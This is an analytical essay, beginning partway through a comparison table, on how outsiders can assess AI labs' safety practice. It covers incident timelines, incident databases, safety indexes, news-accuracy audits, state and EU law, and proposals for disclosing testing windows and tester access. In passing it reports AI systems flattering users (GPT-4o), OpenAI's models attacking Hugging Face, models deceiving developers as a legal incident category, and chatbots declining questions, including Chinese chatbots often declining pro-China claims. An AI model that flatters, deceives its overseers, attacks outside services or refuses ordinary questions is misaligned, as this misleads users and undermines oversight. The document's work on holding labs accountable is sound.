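| Testing window | Unknown | Unknown; staff had it for at least three weeks | Unknown; about five months at most for volunteers | Unknown |
| Document lag | 35 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; long explanation after 8 days |
| Version match | Unknown | Unknown | No, for most of the trial | Yes, in the A/B test |
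| Exposure ramp | Waiting list to everyone in about five weeks | Unknown after a limited start | Volunteers to all US users in 355 days | Everyone within two days |
| Time to detection | 8 days or less | Staff warned before launch | 16 days or less | About 3 days |
| Time to containment | 2 days | Unknown | Unknown | Hours for a first fix, about two days in full |
| Who noticed first | A user in India | Staff | Users | Disputed: staff or users |
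| Repeat faults | Unknown | Unknown | Arguably, in health answers | Yes, a milder form in the restored version |
| Reforms completed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Outside evidence for 2 of 7 |

Seventeen of the 36 cells are wholly or partly unknown. The testing window, the most direct evidence of whether a lab hurried, is unknown for all four products.

The GPT-4o column is the fullest because OpenAI published a dated account of its own mistake. Reporters obtained a recording and screenshots from inside Google, but Bard's column is still nearly empty because leaks reveal arguments much more often than dates.

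An observer therefore has to decide how to score information a company hasn't disclosed. Skipping it rewards silence, and would leave OpenAI with more bad marks than Google simply because OpenAI explained itself. Scoring every gap as a failure is unfair to the company, since nobody may have asked it for the information. The best approach is probably to ask in writing, wait a month, and record any refusal.

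Some of the filled cells also depend on when the clock starts. The detection times for Bing and GPT-4o are far longer if measured from the first warnings. A tracker should print both figures, because the gap between them shows how long a warning went unheeded.

### Why three incidents against one prove little

It would be simpler to count each company's incidents and compare the totals. But a count mixes three things together:

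reported incidents = uses × failure rate × chance that somebody notices and reports the failure

A lab's care shows mainly in the failure rate, and the other two factors can easily swamp it. Take two chatbots, with invented numbers:

| | Popular chatbot | Small chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a month | 1 billion | 2 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 20 |
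| Chance of a report | 10% | 5% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a popular chatbot has ten times as many reported incidents as a small one, but the small one is 100 times as likely to fail per use. The popular chatbot still does more harm in total, so a regulator with only one inspector might reasonably send them there first. But anyone who used the incident count to judge which lab is more careful would pick the wrong one.

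The chance of a report also depends on whether outsiders can see what the product produces, as they could with Grok's hateful posts. Distressed people's conversations with ChatGPT are private, and much of what is known about such cases comes from reporters who went looking for them.

Comparisons based on only a few incidents are also unreliable. Suppose company A has three serious incidents in a year and company B has one, with equally many users and equally attentive critics. If both are equally careful, each incident is like a coin toss between A and B. Of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, eight give a 3–1 split and two give 4–0, so two equally careful companies with four incidents between them would show a split at least this uneven 62.5% of the time.

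At the same three-to-one ratio, it would take about 20 incidents, split 15 to 5, for the probability of such a gap arising by chance to fall below one in twenty. Few labs have that many serious public failures of any one kind. Real incidents also cluster, because one bad change can cause several, so they are less informative than the same number of independent coin tosses.

### What the incident databases record

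The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI, groups those about the same event, and uses AI software to label them. The OECD calls an event that has done harm an "incident" and one that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, the OECD's monitor logged the delay as a hazard, under the title *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The label has some logic, because a risky model was due for release. But a tally of entries by company would count the delay against OpenAI, while a rival that released a similar model without mentioning safety might have no entry.

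The grouping is rough too. Of the 18 articles under that entry, the software labelled 16 as reports of a hazard. It labelled another as background, although that article covers the same postponement, and the last one is about how much water AI uses. (The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view.)

An audit can also add to the count. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The false answers were real, but the entry exists because NewsGuard tested for them, and a chatbot that nobody tests will not appear in an entry of this kind.

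The AI Incident Database, a separate project, relies on people to submit reports, which human editors review and group. Editors should catch an irrelevant article about water, but they can't add a failure that nobody noticed. Both collections are better for finding cases than for ranking companies. If a lab calls a fault unprecedented, searching old entries is a quick way to check.

### Grades for promises and paperwork

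The Future of Life Institute tries to judge companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than the gaps between their scores. Anthropic's average was 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28, on a scale where an A is 4. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap is larger than the disagreement among reviewers. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and both companies' recent delays.

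The institute admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Z.ai's survey answers show why that assumption matters. The company said it had commissioned no independent testing before release, and the reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment. But it ticked every item on a list of emergency measures, including a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI described its procedures in general terms, but its answer is better evidence because it cited the GPT-4o rollback, which the public saw happen.

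Ratings of safety frameworks are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' written plans against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

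These scores rate promises, so a company with a detailed plan that it ignores would score higher than one with a vague plan that it follows. They are still a useful starting point for tracking reforms, because the researchers supported their 780 individual scores with quotations and reasons. An outsider can check whether a quoted promise is still in the company's current framework. The SaferAI researchers did this for some earlier revisions and found commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification.

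### Asking every company the same questions

Audits avoid much of the counting problem, because the auditor chooses how many questions to ask and reads all the answers. Several have tested how AI products handle news:

- The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists rate answers from four chatbots. The full report is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).
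- The Tow Center at Columbia University gave AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked them to identify it. It published the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.
- NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. The latest edition is NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).
- NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

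| Audit | Date of test | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers from 4 chatbots | 45% had a significant problem |
| Tow Center | Published March 2025 | 1,600 queries to 8 search tools | More than 60% wrong |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims, 11 chatbots | More than 28% repeated false claims |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 30 questions, 6 chatbots, 4 search engines | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters |

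The percentages can't be compared across audits, because each audit defines failure differently. Comparing companies within one audit is safer, provided the sample is large enough. In the EBU's study, each chatbot gave roughly 675 answers. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, Copilot in 37%, ChatGPT in 36% and Perplexity in 30%. Gemini's gap is far too large to be chance, and nearly all of it came from bad sourcing. With samples this size, the one-point gap between Copilot and ChatGPT isn't meaningful.

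Even the Gemini result warrants caution. The questions told each chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. The people rating the answers worked for those broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for an audience and want regulators to act. Still, when the BBC compared its own results with an earlier round, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. Any bias among the raters was presumably present in both rounds, so it wouldn't explain the fall.

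According to Search Engine Land, the Tow Center tested each tool with 200 queries, based on ten articles from each of 20 publishers. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools' answers rarely expressed uncertainty. The test is a good way to check whether a search product can cite its sources, but it poorly predicts how the product will handle a question about tax or medicine.

NewsGuard's samples are much smaller. The June 2025 *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) is based on 30 answers from each of 11 chatbots. For a chatbot with a 28% failure rate, a sample of that size gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The average across all the chatbots is more precise, but it can't show which company is better.

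Refusals also complicate these results. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that over that year companies had made their chatbots less likely to decline questions and had connected them to the web. Refusing improves a chatbot's score on this measure because a chatbot that refuses doesn't repeat a falsehood, so some of the increase came from answering more. In August 2026, Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) instead counted failures to debunk a claim, so refusing worsened a chatbot's score. Seven Chinese chatbots failed on 53% of pro-China claims and ten Western ones on 24%, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond.

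Unlike the others, NPR's design included a comparison with ordinary search. NPR checked whether the first page of links offered anything relevant that didn't just repeat the false claim. By that standard, chatbots did better than search links, while the AI summaries above the links did worse. Google's summaries usually debunked the claims, and Bing's usually failed to. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result rests on fewer than 15 answers.

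NPR then sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, and Bing no longer produces a summary for them. Google also said that some of its answers had changed. Withholding a bad summary fixes the problem for that query, but if an auditor repeats the same questions next year, Bing's score will improve even if Microsoft has changed nothing else. Auditors who track companies over time need to keep some questions secret and write new ones of similar difficulty for each round.

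Audits need to be repeated because the products change quickly. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The companies have since replaced the models behind those figures. NewsGuard tests every quarter, but it gives its May 2026 results only to readers who fill in a form.

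### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. They must also publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A document lag above zero may therefore now be illegal for such models.

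The penalties are modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is hard to violate, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. The public will get only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare companies. The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering catastrophic harm, injuries after a company loses control of a model, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Sydney's declarations of love and Google's advice about glue would not have qualified, and GPT-4o's flattery probably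 wouldn't have either.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version signed into law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it has added nothing to the public record. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois SB 315 among the state laws in force or forthcoming.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but most of what companies report under it isn't public. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must also report serious incidents, with the first report due within two to 15 days, depending on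 the harm. The AI Office could use these reports to work out several of the nine measures for every major launch in Europe, but outsiders could do the same only if the office published them.

None of these laws obliges a company to publish the date on which testers received the final model.

### The facts most worth having

That date would add more than any other single fact, because without it nobody can calculate a testing window. It would also be cheap to disclose. Once a model is on sale, the day on which a tester first logged in gives nothing away to competitors. A system card could include a short form:

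1. When each testing group received the final version, and when its access ended.
2. Whether the company changed the model or its safeguards after that, and how.
3. When staff outside the development team could start using the model.
4. How many people had access at each step of the release.
5. When someone found each serious fault, and who it was.

Testers could confirm the first item from their own records, but their contracts are the obstacle. OpenAI's contracts, for example, require testers to get its approval before publishing. A clause that lets testers publish their dates of access would solve this without exposing any secrets.

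Testers can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, because they usually send questions over the internet to a model on the company's computers. Someone with inside access has to check. The company could compute a hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and an auditor could compare it with the hash of the model that customers use. A mismatch might be innocent, since companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, but the auditor would at least know to ask what changed. A match wouldn't cover the filters or the system prompt, which are separate from the model. The outside assessors whom OpenAI has agreed to host on site would be well placed to make this check, and to confirm when staff began using a model.

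With user numbers, outsiders could calculate the rate of incidents per user. Companies already publish these numbers when they are flattering, and a regulator could require them at each step of a rollout.

The list of faults is the most sensitive item because a company can't publish an unfixed security hole. The company could give the full list to an auditor immediately and later release a redacted version that keeps the dates.

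Dates alone don't show how good the testing was. Charnock and colleagues propose describing each outside test by one of three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only question the model and get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also get limited access to its internal workings and substantial information. At the highest, they can inspect everything and retrain the model to see what it could be made to do. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for a leap in ability. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and these levels would give regulators a standard to hold companies to.

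The main objections are that testers might leak valuable secrets and that supervising them takes up staff time. Other industries manage these problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a single employee who deals with the auditors. Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could do the same.

Current practice is below the higher proposed levels. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, three answers described the deepest access that any outside tester had received. Two described a model without its usual refusals and the third described turning off safety filters, but all three belong to the lowest proposed level. Two companies reported that their longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks, and neither selected the option for more than three weeks.

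Too few people are also available to do the checking. OpenAI identified only three of its testers as having no financial ties to the company: METR and the American and British government institutes. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity, so only the two government institutes were left.
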